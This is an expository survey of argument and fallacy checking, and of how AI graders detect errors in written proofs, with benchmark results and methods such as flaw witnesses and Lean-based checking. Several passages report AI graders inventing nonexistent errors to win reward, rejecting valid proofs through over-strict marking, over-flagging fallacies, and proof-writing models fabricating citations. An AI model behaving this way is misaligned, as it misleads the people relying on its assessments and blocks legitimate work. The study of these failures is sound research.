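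In He and Liu's example, a paper claims that a new method improves accuracy on a certain kind of data. The rule for inferring an improvement from a controlled experiment comes with three critical questions, which any argument of that type must answer. They ask whether the assignment was random, whether the sample was large enough, and whether the effect holds on other data. In one version, the paper doesn't answer the last question. The checker rejects any argument that leaves a mandatory question open, so the claim lacks a complete argument and its status is "gap". In another version, the paper answers the question, but a critic cites a recorded experiment in which the effect vanished when the data changed. The rule lists such a change as an exception, so the undercut succeeds and the claim's status is "defeated". The paper's arithmetic, that 0.71 is less than 0.74, remains "justified".

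The fourth status, "contested", applies, for example, to two arguments that attack only each other. A defeated argument can recover if someone defeats its attacker.

These verdicts are exact, but they depend on what people put into the system. The checker can't verify that a formal claim matches the English sentence beside it, or that a measurement is accurate. Only declared exceptions can undercut an argument, so a critic who discovers an unforeseen exception has to get the rules changed before using it.

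### Who has to prove what

Each of these attacks commits the critic to a claim that needs support. A critic can also simply ask a question, as the rule for experiments does. Krabbe sets out the options with a dispute about hiring. Wilma says that the department should appoint Jill because it has too few women, and Bruce can respond in five ways:

| Bruce's response | Who has to argue next |
|---|---|
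| He agrees. | Nobody |
| He asks whether the figures on women are right. | Wilma |
| He asks for further reasons to choose Jill. | Wilma |
| He objects that Jack is better qualified. | Bruce |
| He says that the argument is irrelevant and out of order. | Bruce |

A critic who asks "why does that follow?" hasn't shown that the argument is invalid and doesn't need to. If the arguer has no answer, the argument has a gap, and a checker should report that the step is inconclusive. Such questions have to stop somewhere, or the critic could keep demanding another premise to justify each inference, as the Tortoise does in Lewis Carroll's "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles".

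The last response is the most demanding. For Krabbe, a fallacy is a breach of the rules for a discussion that aims to resolve a disagreement. If Bruce accuses Wilma of one, he has to show that she broke a rule, and she doesn't have to prove her innocence. Suppose she has argued as follows:

- Everyone does what Simon does.
- Everyone is doing a handspring.
- So Simon is doing a handspring.

Bruce says that this affirms the consequent: if Simon does something, everyone does it; everyone is doing it; so Simon is doing it. He now has to defend the charge. Wilma answers with a finer analysis, like the one that rescued the raining argument. She points out that the second premise is enough by itself, because "everyone" includes Simon, so Bruce has to drop the charge.

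If Wilma admits that the argument is invalid, she can still ask why that breaks the rules. The rules might, for example, forbid only invalid arguments that a few standard checks would have caught. Bruce must then show that those checks would have caught hers. If he succeeds, she has to withdraw the argument. If he never convinces her that it is invalid, she is acquitted, but as in a court, this means only that Bruce failed to prove the charge.

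### What a fallacy's name adds

Karel Lambert and William Ulrich argued in a 1980 textbook that the names of informal fallacies, such as *ad hominem* (attacking the person), add nothing useful. On their view, an invalid argument has a counterexample, and any other label for it is irrelevant. Govier replies in *Four Reasons There are No Fallacies?* that invalidity is neither necessary nor sufficient for a fallacy. "The Bible is true; so the Bible is true" begs the question even though it is valid. A forecast based on a century of weather records is invalid, since the weather could break the pattern, but it may be good reasoning.

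Govier defines a fallacy as a mistake in reasoning that people make fairly often and tends to look like good reasoning. A critic who alleges a fallacy therefore makes several claims that its name alone doesn't support: that the arguer reasoned in a particular way, that this reasoning is mistaken, that the mistake belongs to a known type, and that mistakes of this type are common and deceptive.

The claim about how the arguer reasoned is often the hardest to defend. Govier imagines someone who predicts a fall election because the government always puts out a lot of propaganda in the spring before one, and it has done so this spring. Read as a deduction, this argument affirms the consequent. It could also be an inference to the best explanation, in which case there may be nothing wrong with it. Finocchiaro suspected that many textbook fallacies exist only because critics choose the harsher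 reading.

Govier answers him with a real chain letter. It describes people who sent out twenty copies and won money, and others who broke the chain and lost their jobs or died. The letter is meant to frighten readers into sending copies, which works only if they think copying causes the luck. Its only evidence is that one event followed the other, so on any reading faithful to the text, the letter contains the fallacy of inferring a cause from mere sequence.

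A countermodel, such as a world in which the lottery winner was simply lucky, would be of little use here, because every argument from experience has one, including the good ones. A critic does better to point out that the letter leaves out everyone who threw it away and came to no harm.

Krabbe's account suits a conversation in which Wilma can say what she meant. Govier's defence also covers absent authors, whom a critic has to judge from the text and its context. The evidence from these is overwhelming for the chain letter but not for the remark about the election, and calling the remark a fallacy wouldn't strengthen the evidence.

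### How well people and language models label fallacies

Researchers test automatic fallacy detectors on collections of short texts that people have labelled with a type of fallacy or with "none". Singh, Pathak and Singh (2026), in *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection*, found that the "none" texts rarely include the most informative cases, which are good arguments of the same type as a fallacy. For example, citing a climatologist about the climate and citing a talk-show host about it are both appeals to expert opinion, but only the second fails the critical question of whether the source is an expert. With so few good appeals to authority among the "none" texts, a detector that flags every appeal to authority would do well. Two annotators examined 183 "none" texts from four collections and found only 3 good arguments of a type that the detectors associate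 with fallacies.

The researchers had a language model write the missing arguments. For each fallacious comment it wrote an acceptable argument of the same type on the same topic. ("Acceptable" here means that the argument passes its critical question, not that it is valid in the logician's sense.) They then compared how often detectors wrongly flagged the "none" texts in one collection, CoCoLoFa, and the new arguments:

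| Detector | "None" texts flagged | New arguments flagged |
|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, a small model trained on the collection | 16.6% | 58.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.1% | 37.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53.9% | 66.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32.5% | 33.0% |

To rule out that the new arguments were just harder, the researchers also had the model write careful arguments of a different type on the same topics. ModernBERT labelled 85.9% of these with the fallacy that matches their own type, and only 0.4% with the fallacy in the original comment. ModernBERT had learned to recognize types of argument but not to judge whether they were used properly.

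Other evidence in the study supports this. Three people reviewed a sample of 72 of the new arguments and confirmed 67 as acceptable, so hidden fallacies explain little of the result. ModernBERT also flagged 7 of 13 arguments of this kind that the annotators had found in the original collections. The exact rates matter less because they depend on how the researchers wrote the arguments and what question they asked. When they asked the three larger models only whether a text contained a fallacy, all three flagged the new arguments less often than the "none" texts. None of these models could reason in writing before answering, and the stronger Claude model confused type with misuse less than the weaker one, so better models that can reason first might do well.

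An earlier test of nine language models, *Socrates or Smartypants* (2025), also found that they tend to report too many fallacies. For example, Claude 3.7 flagged the advice that beginners should start on a flat board as too general.

People have trouble with these labels too. *Fine-grained Fallacy Detection with Human Label Variation* (2025) reports that, for all but four types of fallacy, at least half of the text that annotators marked with one type also carried another label. Two critics who name different fallacies in the same passage may therefore both be right. In *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred* (2025), people marked about 87% of 1,000 arguments as fallacious. All the arguments were taken from a collection of fallacies or rewritten from it in more emotional language. Because the set contained no good arguments, someone who called everything a fallacy would have scored 100%,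 and the figure can't show how often people raise false alarms. A judge's confidence also doesn't reveal much about whether a fallacy is present. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), people were about equally confident in their ratings of online comments whether or not the comments contained a fallacy.

People can still agree with each other much more than they agree with models. In *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026), two people classified the same 179 failures of reasoning by language models. Their agreement was 0.66, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with them at no more than 0.09, and Qwen2.5-32b did worse than chance. A model's label for a flaw is therefore weak evidence about what the flaw is, even when the model is right that something went wrong. A checker can still use the label to choose which critical question to ask, such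 as whether the quoted authority is an expert in the field.

### Do real disputes have premises and steps?

The blogger Scott Alexander thinks that most disputes don't fit this framework. In *Your Attempt To Solve Debate Will Not Work*, he explains why he turns down grant applications for argument maps, diagrams that break a case into premises and conclusions so that critics can mark the faulty parts. His example is the claim that COVID lockdowns hurt the economy. Even if everyone accepted this claim, it wouldn't follow that lockdowns are bad. Someone would still have to measure the damage, weigh it against the benefits of a particular lockdown, and defend a view about what is good for people. An opponent who cares about civil rights could then call the whole calculation irrelevant. Alexander adds that disputes rarely depend on a false fact or a named fallacy, and that a supposed fallacy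 can be useful. For example, he knows little about Alex Jones's arguments about the Sandy Hook shooting, but considers Jones's record of lying a good reason to doubt them.

Levi (1995), in *The Case of the Missing Premise*, had made a related objection, that the mistake is to insist on restating an argument as a sequence of premises and a conclusion. According to Govier, Levi holds that premises seem to be missing only because analysts force arguments into this form and strip away the context and voice that would help interpret them.

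The lockdown example can also be used to defend argument maps. If Bruce asked Wilma why harm to the economy makes lockdowns bad, she would answer with the considerations that Alexander lists. Once she has written them down, the two can see whether they disagree about the size of the damage, which evidence might settle, or about rights, which evidence won't settle. A map also doesn't have to consist of valid arguments. Jones's record can be a defeasible reason to doubt what he says, and Govier likewise allows that facts about a person's character may make a claim less credible without showing that it is false.

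Alexander's point about weighing evidence is harder to answer. He describes a panel discussion about AI risk in which some people put a lot of weight on a theoretical argument for an intelligence explosion, while others distrusted such arguments and assumed that things rarely change very fast. Nobody had a fact wrong or committed a fallacy. If someone entered the two positions in LARA as arguments that attack each other, with no other attacks on either, the checker would mark both conclusions as contested, which the panel already knew.

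## AI models that look for errors in written proofs

Mathematicians mostly agree on what a written proof assumes and what counts as a mistake in it, so proofs are a clearer test of an AI critic than disputes about lockdowns. In an example from *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026), an AI-written solution to an olympiad problem claims that every root of rᵏ + rᵏ⁻¹ + … + r − k = 0 other than 1 has an absolute value below 1. A language model correctly objected that −2 is a root when k = 2, which anyone can confirm, since 4 − 2 − 2 = 0.

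The number −2 is a flaw witness. Many objections from AI graders come with nothing so easy to check.

### Two ways to misjudge a proof

A grader can accept a bad proof or reject a good one. The usual terms for these mistakes are confusing because they aren't used consistently. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, call accepting a bad proof a false positive, while Sun calls it a false negative. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) adds a third mistake, rejecting a bad proof but naming the wrong step.

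A grader that gives every proof the same verdict can still have high accuracy. Human markers rejected 71.5% of the proofs in one olympiad sample, so a program that rejected every proof would have been 71.5% accurate. Many researchers therefore report a balanced F1 score, which is 2ab/(a + b), where *a* is the share of good proofs the grader accepts and *b* is the share of bad proofs it rejects. A program that rejects every proof scores zero on this measure.

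Kong and colleagues used this score on VerifierBench, a collection of 888 AI-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral-exam level that experts had marked. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96.4% of the good proofs but rejected only 37.9% of the bad ones, for a score of 54.4. GPT-5.5 accepted fewer of the good proofs (78.9%) but rejected more of the bad ones (73.3%), for a score of 76.0.

Training can bias a grader towards accepting flawed proofs or rejecting good ones. Suppose a developer shows a model only flawed proofs and rewards it for every flaw it reports. The model is never penalized for objecting, so it learns to object to everything, including good proofs. Adding a few good proofs doesn't solve the problem, because a model that always objects is still right 90% of the time if 90% of the examples are flawed.

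When Kong and colleagues added difficult examples, most of them flawed, to their grader's training data, the grader rejected more bad proofs (79.8%, up from 72.1%) but accepted fewer good ones (56.8%, down from 66.1%). They then had AI models repair flawed proofs by following the experts' corrections, and added the repaired proofs as good examples. After this training, the grader accepted 81.4% of good proofs and rejected 77.0% of bad ones.

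### Checking whether a reported flaw exists

A grader can reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) explain in *DeepSeekMath-V2* how their first training method allowed this. Their grader, which they call a verifier, lists the issues it finds in a proof and then gives a score: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. Apart from a formatting check, the reward depended only on how close this score was to an expert's.

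Suppose a proof fails at step 7, and the verifier gives it 0 because of an imaginary error in step 3. The expert also gave it 0, so the verifier gets the full reward. Nothing in the training discourages it from inventing errors in bad proofs.

Shao and colleagues added a second check, called meta-verification. Experts rated some of the verifier's analyses on whether the reported issues existed and justified the score. The researchers trained a second model to predict these ratings, then multiplied the verifier's reward by the predicted rating. The verifier therefore got no reward for a correct score of 0 if its analysis got the lowest rating.

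After this change, the average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on proofs set aside for testing. Its scores were no more accurate than before, so any improvement was in the reasons it gave. But the ratings came from the second model, and the verifier had been trained to get high ratings from it, so some of the gain may come from analyses that the second model rates higher but that are no more accurate. Ratings from experts would have been better evidence of whether the analyses improved.

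The researchers also used the two checks to label new proofs for training without human help. The verifier analyses a proof many times, and the second check examines every analysis that reports a problem. If the second check confirms enough of the analyses that give the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If it confirms none of the reported problems, the proof gets a 1. In unclear cases, the researchers discard the proof or send it to an expert, which amounts to calling the result inconclusive. They report that these labels agreed well with expert judgments, but give no figure.

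A score of 1 from this procedure means that repeated searches found no flaw. As with a failed search for countermodels, the strength of this evidence depends on how good the search was. The search seems to have been good on at least one contest, the 2024 Putnam competition. Experts judged 11 of the system's 12 proofs completely correct, and the proofs of fully solved problems had passed all 64 of the system's own checks.

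Kong and colleagues measured how often graders reject a bad proof for the wrong reason. Experts had recorded where and why each bad proof in VerifierBench fails, and a language model compared each grader's explanation with theirs. GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of the bad proofs but gave a satisfactory explanation for only 55.1% of all bad proofs, so about a quarter of its correct rejections had a wrong or incomplete reason. Counting only the well-explained rejections reduced its balanced score from 76.0 to 64.9. The best grader on this measure, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored 65.1.

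The model that compared the explanations, gpt-oss-120b, agreed with human assessors 96.7% of the time. When it graded proofs itself, it rejected only 38.7% of the bad ones. Recognizing a correct criticism is much easier with an expert's answer for comparison, but the second check in DeepSeekMath-V2 is done without one.

### Sun's procedure: no flaw without a witness

Sun tries to prevent invented flaws through instructions alone, without training a new model. The agent runs on GPT-5.4 and works as follows:

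1. It splits the proof into small deductions and marks each one open.
2. It rewrites an open step in more detail, keeping the same conclusion and the same route to it. It also lists what the step uses: statements from the proof, substantial results from elsewhere, and routine background such as algebra.
3. It marks the step verified if the detailed version works and every outside result has a proof or a precise source.
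4. It marks the step flawed only if it can state a flaw witness.
5. In a confirmation phase, it investigates whether the witness really defeats the step. If not, the step is open again.
6. It accepts the proof if every step is verified and rejects it if a flaw survives confirmation. It also rejects the proof, without a witness, after five rounds in a row in which it has neither verified an open step nor split one into smaller steps.

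Sun illustrates the second stage with the usual proof that the square root of 2 is irrational. One step goes from "a² is even" to "a is even". It uses two facts from the proof, that a is an integer and that a² is even, and a theorem from outside the proof, that an integer with an even square is even. The agent has to support this theorem before it can mark the step verified.

The agent may not replace the author's argument with a different one that works. This rule keeps it focused on whether the derivation is correct. Otherwise, it could repair a bad step and then report that the proof was fine.

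The confirmation phase can correct a serious mistake. In one run, the agent marked a step of a valid proof as flawed because it seemed to contradict a published theorem. When the agent reread the source, it found that the theorem was about a different construction. It reopened the step and later verified it.

### Results on 21 research proofs

Sun tested the agent on 21 AI-written answers to questions from First Proof, a set of ten problems that mathematicians took from their own unpublished research. Experts had found 11 of the proofs valid and 10 invalid. To get credit for rejecting an invalid proof, a system also had to identify a bad step. The figures are averages over three trials:

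| System | Valid proofs accepted (of 11) | Invalid proofs rejected (of 10) | Total correct (of 21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, judging the whole proof | 8.33 | 7.67 | 16 |
| Codex 5.4, judging the whole proof | 7.33 | 8 | 15.33 |
| Codex 5.4, reading sentence by sentence | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Sun's agent | 8 | 10 | 18 |

The table doesn't support Sun's claims that the agent's constraints are "indispensable" and that the agent significantly outperforms all the alternatives. The sentence-by-sentence reader did not have to sort and record what each step uses, and it judged the same number of proofs correctly. The agent rejected one more invalid proof, which matters if accepting a bad proof is the worse mistake, but it also rejected one more valid proof.

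The comparison also can't isolate the effect of the flaw-witness rule, because the sentence-by-sentence reader followed that rule too and had the same confirmation phase. Both systems did better than the two that judged whole proofs, but they also read in smaller pieces and returned to unresolved steps, so any of these differences could explain the result.

A perfect record on ten invalid proofs is weak evidence that a system is reliable, because one that accepts a fifth of invalid proofs would still have about an 11% chance of rejecting all ten. The three other systems all accepted one of the ten, known as 7A. Sun later ran the agent ten times on a shortened version of 7A, and it accepted the proof once.

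Gemini 3.1 Pro judged all 21 proofs correctly when Sun asked it to find any flaws or nontrivial gaps. Sun suspects that its training included online discussions of First Proof. This is more plausible because a preview version of the same model rejected only 49% of bad proofs in tests by Kong and colleagues. At that rate, it would have less than one chance in a thousand of rejecting ten out of ten bad proofs. But the prompts and proofs were different, so the prompt may partly explain the better result.

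Sun discarded any run of the agent whose logs mentioned First Proof. This would exclude runs that found the answers through a web search, but not runs that drew on what GPT-5.4 had learned about them in training, so the same concern applies to the agent.

Proof 7A also shows that an agent can pick the right step but give a bad reason. The proof assumes that a manifold of a certain kind exists and derives a contradiction. It uses the claim that a space covering another twice over has twice the other's Euler characteristic (a generalization of the count V − E + F). This is true for finite complexes, but the proof applies it to an infinite one, where Sun says it fails.

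The agent objected that the claim contradicted facts established earlier in the proof. The claim did contradict them, but this was a proof by contradiction, where even correct steps eventually lead to a contradiction. A proper witness would have been a pair of spaces for which the claim is false. Sun notes that GPT-5.4 could hardly have found such a pair online.

### Valid proofs that the agent rejected

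The agent rejected three valid proofs because it didn't account for assumptions that specialists take for granted. Two, 10A and 10B, divide by the diagonal entries of a matrix, which specialists assume to be positive, as in the example in the first section. The third, 7B, concerns a subgroup of a certain kind of Lie group (a group of continuous symmetries). Specialists assume the Lie group is linear, meaning it can be written as a group of matrices, but the general definition doesn't require this.

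Written proofs leave some premises unstated. For example, a matrix with a zero on its diagonal can be a counterexample to a step as written, but not once someone adds the unstated premise that the entries are positive. A critic and an author can therefore agree on every calculation and still disagree about whether there is an error. They first have to settle which premises the proof may use.

The agent can dismiss such an objection in the confirmation phase only if it has learned the convention or can find it. When Sun added the linearity condition and a sketch of the reference solution, the agent accepted 7B after raising and withdrawing two mistaken objections. The sketch may have helped as much as the condition.

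Excessive strictness is also common on larger collections. In one analysis of VerifierBench, GPT-5.5 rejected 95 good proofs, and Kong and colleagues attributed 94 of these rejections to over-strict marking. The model treated conventional omissions, equivalent formulations and harmless choices of notation as errors. A weaker model, Intern-S2-Preview-35B, rejected only 17 good proofs, but it accepted 251 bad ones, while GPT-5.5 accepted 112.

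### Which mistakes leave something to point to

How easily a critic can produce a witness depends on the kind of mistake. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026), in *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, sorted the failures that the mathematicians behind First Proof had described into four types:

- *Fabricated citations.* Several AI-written answers cited lemmas from work by Hill, Hopkins and Ravenel that do not exist. A critic can look up the source.
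- *Smuggled premises.* A model asserts something substantial as if it were common knowledge. One question asked whether a probability distribution from quantum field theory remains equivalent to itself after a shift. The model's answer relied on the distribution being equivalent to a simpler one, which it called a fundamental result. That is false in three dimensions. A critic needs a proof or a reliable source to show this.
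- *A changed problem.* One question asked for a random process whose rules don't simply build in the desired outcome. The model used a standard method that does exactly that. A critic can quote the condition that the answer violates.
- *Local steps that may not fit together.* A model showed that a surface can be smoothed near each of its corners, but never checked that these local changes are compatible where they overlap. Every statement it proved may be true.

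In the last case, the critic can point to a missing argument but not to a false statement. The step should be marked inconclusive unless the critic can also prove that the changes are incompatible. A grader that must produce a flaw witness before rejecting a step would leave this one undecided, while a grader that must choose between correct and incorrect would have to reject an argument that may still be repairable.

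Banerjee and Bhattacharjee then had Gemini 2.5 Flash write eight proofs for three of the questions. All eight were wrong. The two researchers confirmed no fabricated citations, but found at least one important smuggled premise in every proof. A common proposal for reducing such errors is to let models look up papers, but a search for a cited paper can't expose a false claim that has no citation.

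Banerjee and Bhattacharjee also built a tool to find smuggled premises. It searches for phrases such as "well-known" and "standard argument", then uses a language model to judge whether the claim is substantial, necessary to the proof and unsupported. All five claims it flagged were smuggled premises, but they came from only four of the eight proofs. In the other four, the model that wrote the proofs had used a real theorem or formula outside the conditions in which it holds, without any such phrase. Eight proofs from one mid-range model are too limited a sample to show how common each type of error is, and Banerjee and Bhattacharjee say that stronger models may fail differently.

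### Marking whole proofs

Larger test collections give a better idea of how well graders perform, but the results depend heavily on what help the grader gets. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) introduced ProofBench, which contains 435 AI-written solutions to 145 competition problems. Experts marked each solution from 0 to 7.

When OpenAI's o3 marked the solutions with no help, its scores were off by 1.68 points on average and tended to be too high, by 0.92 points. With a reference solution and a marking scheme, its average error fell to 0.96 and its scores no longer tended to be too high. The best grader, ProofGrader, combined several runs and had an average error of 0.93.

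Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, found that cheap graders can match expensive ones if they have a reference solution. On 200 olympiad proofs, gpt-oss-120b agreed with human pass-or-fail decisions 87.5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 85.5%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Gpt-oss-120b cost about a hundredth as much.

*Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) reports less encouraging results. It tested several cheaper models, including gpt-oss-120b, and found each either too inaccurate or biased towards proofs from particular models. Kong and colleagues also found gpt-oss-120b far too lenient when it had only the problem and the proof. Access to a reference solution probably explains much of the difference, because the grader can then compare two arguments instead of working out the mathematics itself, but new research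 results have no reference solution.

*QEDBENCH* (2026), a study of university-level proofs, found that AI graders are considerably more lenient in some fields of mathematics than in others, but show little or no preference for proofs from their own model family.

The newest method for giving partial marks comes from *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026). A model writes a justification for every possible mark from 0 to 7, then repeatedly rates how fair these justifications are, focusing mostly on the marks that look most promising or that it has examined least. This improved agreement with experts by 26.4% over ProofGrader and reduced the marking error by 14%.

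Ospanov and colleagues tested graders on 48 solutions in which people had planted errors. Two experts gave the same mark to only 58% of the solutions, though their marks were within one point of each other on 85%. The experts still agreed with each other more closely than any of the 20 models agreed with the expert marks.

### Finding the bad step

ProcessBench, a 2024 test, measures how well a model finds the first error in a solution. Most of its problems have a short final answer. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a specialized grader, scored 78.3 on ProcessBench and 37.3 on Hard2Verify, a harder test.

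*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests AI graders on 200 AI-written solutions to recent olympiad-level problems. Mathematicians spent over 500 hours labelling the solutions' 1,860 steps, marking a step wrong if it was false, lacked enough support, or depended on an earlier mistake. The weaker graders accepted almost everything. Even Seed-OSS-36B, a relatively strong open-weight grader, accepted a general claim that the solution had proved for only one value.

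GPT-5 had the best balanced score for labelling steps, 85.8. Finding the first wrong step was harder. GPT-5 scored 69.7 when Pandit and colleagues asked it for that step directly, and 75.7 when they had it label every step and took the first one it marked wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained even more from labelling every step, but some weaker models did worse. At least for strong models, this fits Sun's result that reading a proof sentence by sentence works better than judging it all at once.

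By August 2026 the best score had hardly changed. Wang and colleagues measured 85.3 for the newer GPT-5.4 with the original prompt and 83.9 with their own, more detailed prompt. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.7 with the detailed prompt. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* proposes rewriting proofs in a more explicit form, but this was no better than the baseline at finding every marked error in a Hard2Verify proof.

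Several weaker graders can do nearly as well as the best one if their objections are combined sensibly. Wang and colleagues ran three copies of gpt-oss-120b and let them discuss the errors they had found. Together, the copies scored 82.3. The whole test cost $12.35, compared with $79.13 for a single pass by Claude Opus 4.6. Most of the gain came from pooling the objections, and the discussion added little on average.

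Majority voting worked badly because different graders often detect different errors. If only one of three graders flags a real mistake, the other two outvote it. In Wang and colleagues' tests, majority votes caught only 38% to 63% of the bad steps. If the priority is to keep bad proofs out, it is better to let a single objection block a proof. Grayzel found that when all three graders had to pass a proof, human markers agreed with 85.5% of the passes, compared with 74.4% under majority voting. But the stricter rule passed only 77.7% of the good proofs, while majority voting passed 91.2%.

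Hard2Verify scores measure only whether a grader identifies which steps are wrong, so an objection to a wrong step counts as a success even if the reason given is invented. Wang and colleagues tested separately whether the reasons are useful. A panel of models flagged problems in 877 solutions to questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and the model that had written the solutions then tried the questions again. It got 71.2% right when it was given only the steps the panel had flagged, and 76.2% when it was also given the panel's explanations and ratings of how serious each problem was.

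Of the flagged solutions, 505 already had the right final answer, although some may have reached it through faulty reasoning. Even with the explanations, the model changed 18 of those answers to wrong ones. Some of these changes might have happened on any second attempt, but a model that follows a mistaken criticism can also abandon a correct solution.

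## Translating disputed steps into statements a machine can prove or disprove

An AI grader usually states its objection in prose, and someone then has to judge whether the objection is right. A model can instead translate some disputed steps into a formal language such as Lean, and a program can then try to prove or disprove them. Researchers call this translation autoformalization.

*FaithSieve* includes an example from a problem about a quadratic. The solution has correctly reached two equations:

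- 12a − 2b = 20
- 9a + b = 14

It then concludes that a = 4/3. An attempt to settle such a step can end in three ways:

- *Refuted.* If a is 4/3, the second equation makes b equal to 2, and 12a − 2b is then 12 instead of 20. The equations therefore imply that a is not 4/3, and Lean accepted a proof of this.
- *Proved.* If the solution had concluded that a = 8/5, a prover could have confirmed it. Doubling the second equation and adding it to the first gives 30a = 48.
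- *Inconclusive.* Suppose the translation left out the first equation. The second allows a to be 4/3 (with b = 2) or 1 (with b = 5), so neither "a = 4/3" nor "a ≠ 4/3" follows from it, and a prover would look for both proofs in vain. The verdict is the same if the translation is complete but the prover runs out of time.

The paper's explanation of the refutation mistakenly gives 30a = 24 and a = 4/5. The refutation still holds because it needs only a ≠ 4/3, which is all that Lean checked.

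Proving the opposite of a step's conclusion refutes the step only if its premises can all be true together. Here they can, since a = 8/5 and b = −2/5 satisfy both equations. In a proof by contradiction, the premises are inconsistent by design, so a prover could derive the opposite of a correct step's conclusion. Sun's agent made a similar mistake with proof 7A. A counterexample avoids this problem because a correct step has none. The values above are a counterexample to this step because they satisfy both equations but make "a = 4/3" false.

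### How a correct formal proof can mislead

A prover can bypass a flawed step. Suppose a solution argues from A to B and then from B to C. If A implies C, a strong prover may prove it another way, which doesn't establish whether either step in the solution is valid. Checking smaller pieces helps, but not always. A pupil who reduces 16/64 to 1/4 by striking out the 6s takes a single small step, and Lean can easily prove that the two fractions are equal. To catch the mistake, someone would have to translate the pupil's general rule about cancelling digits, which fails for 16/61 because it gives 1.

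A translation can also change the claim. If a translator mistakenly added "b = 2" to the two equations above, a = 4/3 would follow from the second one, and Lean would accept the bad step. Lean checks only the statement it receives, so it can't detect that a translator has dropped an assumption, reversed an implication or weakened a conclusion.

### How FaithSieve checks a proof

*FaithSieve* tries to guard against both dangers. Its output is either "correct" or the number of the first bad step, and it works as follows:

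1. *Split the proof.* A language model breaks each numbered step into smaller transitions, under instructions not to correct any mistakes. For each transition, it records the available assumptions and the current goal, before and after. An olympiad proof has about 16 transitions on average.
2. *Choose what to check.* The model gives each transition a suspicion score from 0 to 1. The system takes the earliest one that scores above 0.6, along with up to six transitions before it.
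3. *State the obligation.* An obligation is a statement that must be true for the transition to be correct, and its form depends on the type of transition. If the proof splits into cases, the cases must cover every possibility. If it offers an object as an example, the object must have the required property. If it replaces one goal with another, the new goal must be enough to establish the old one. When a transition both introduces a fact and changes the goal, the fact gets its own obligation, because otherwise the system could rely on it before checking it.
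4. *Translate the obligation into Lean.* A model compares the translation with the original and scores how faithful it is. If the score is too low, the translator revises the statement and tries again.
5. *Prove or refute it.* For obligations that look right, the prover tries to prove the statement. For those that look wrong, it tries to prove the negation or verify a counterexample. It stops after ten minutes. A simpler program handles pure arithmetic such as 1² + 2² = 7, which it would refute.
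6. *Combine the evidence.* The system traces the results back to the original numbered steps and names the earliest one with reliable evidence against it. If there is none, a language model weighs whatever evidence there is and either accepts the proof or picks a risky step.

The last stage allows the system to reject a proof without formally refuting any step, in which case the verdict is a model's judgment rather than a certificate.

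The faithfulness score in stage 4 is

S = √(P × C) × H

P measures how well the Lean statement preserves the original premises, and C measures how well it preserves the conclusion. The model lists the separate parts of the premises and the conclusion, rates every part from 0 (missing or contradicted) to 1 (exactly preserved), and averages the ratings for each score. H is the average of five broader ratings: whether the statement is about the same step, involves the same objects, keeps the direction of any implication, keeps premises and conclusions in their roles, and is a real mathematical claim instead of an empty one.

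If a translation keeps only one of the two equations, P is 0.5. With C = 1 and H = 0.9, the score is √0.5 × 0.9, or about 0.64. Because the formula multiplies the three numbers, a conclusion unrelated to the original makes the score 0, however well the premises match. A statement that reverses an implication could still score fairly well overall, so the system sets separate minimums for direction, roles and the conclusion.

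The model that assigns these ratings makes mistakes. Two experts reviewed 135 Lean statements and judged 115 of them faithful. The gate, the test a statement must pass before the system uses it, accepted 105 of the faithful statements but also 13 of the 20 unfaithful ones. Some of the 13 had an extra assumption, some had a weaker conclusion, and some were trivially true.

### What the formal evidence adds

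The researchers tested the system on 350 olympiad-style proofs that GPT-4o had written, 153 correct and 197 flawed. An exact answer names the first bad step, or accepts a correct proof. All versions in the table used GPT-5.4:

| Version | Exact answers | Good and bad proofs told apart |
|---|---|---|
| Direct judging of the whole proof | 72.29% | 88.29% |
| Full *FaithSieve* | 81.43% | 93.71% |
| Without Lean or the arithmetic program | 73.43% | 88.00% |
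| Without the faithfulness gate | 70.86% | 86.29% |
| Without the small transitions | 60.86% | 72.29% |

Without the gate, the system did slightly worse than with no formal evidence, though the difference is only nine proofs. A Lean proof of the wrong statement can evidently do harm. It is harder to tell how much of the drop from 81.43% comes from removing the gate itself. The gate made a modest difference in the experts' sample, where 15% of all the statements were unfaithful, compared with 11% of those it accepted. The version without the gate also accepted lower-confidence translations, which may explain part of the drop.

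The full system gave 32 more exact answers than direct judging. Nineteen of these came from wrongly rejecting fewer correct proofs (14 instead of 33), and the other 13 came from locating errors better. The system was no better at detecting flawed proofs, since both methods accepted 8 of the 197.

Detecting that a proof is flawed is easier than locating the flaw. In 43 of its 65 remaining mistakes, the system correctly rejected a flawed proof but named the wrong step. Some of these mistakes may begin in the first stage. Experts examined 50 of the splits and found that only 43 preserved the first error.

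The system also gave more exact answers than direct judging on 200 university-level proofs (84.5% against 75.0%). However, it uses about 137 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) as a single direct judgment. Using that many tokens on repeated direct judgments doesn't seem to help. In a separate test with a smaller model, taking the majority of 241 direct judgments gave 51% exact answers, while the full system gave 61% with about the same number of tokens.

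### Training a model to find counterexamples

Refuting a general claim usually requires a counterexample. Most AI provers have had little practice at finding them, because they are trained mainly to prove true theorems. *Learning to Disprove* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) creates practice problems by removing one hypothesis from a theorem that has a Lean proof, then asking for an object that satisfies the remaining hypotheses but not the conclusion.

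One of their theorems concerns sequences of whole numbers in which

x(n) = x(n−1) − x(n−2) + x(n−3) − x(n−4)

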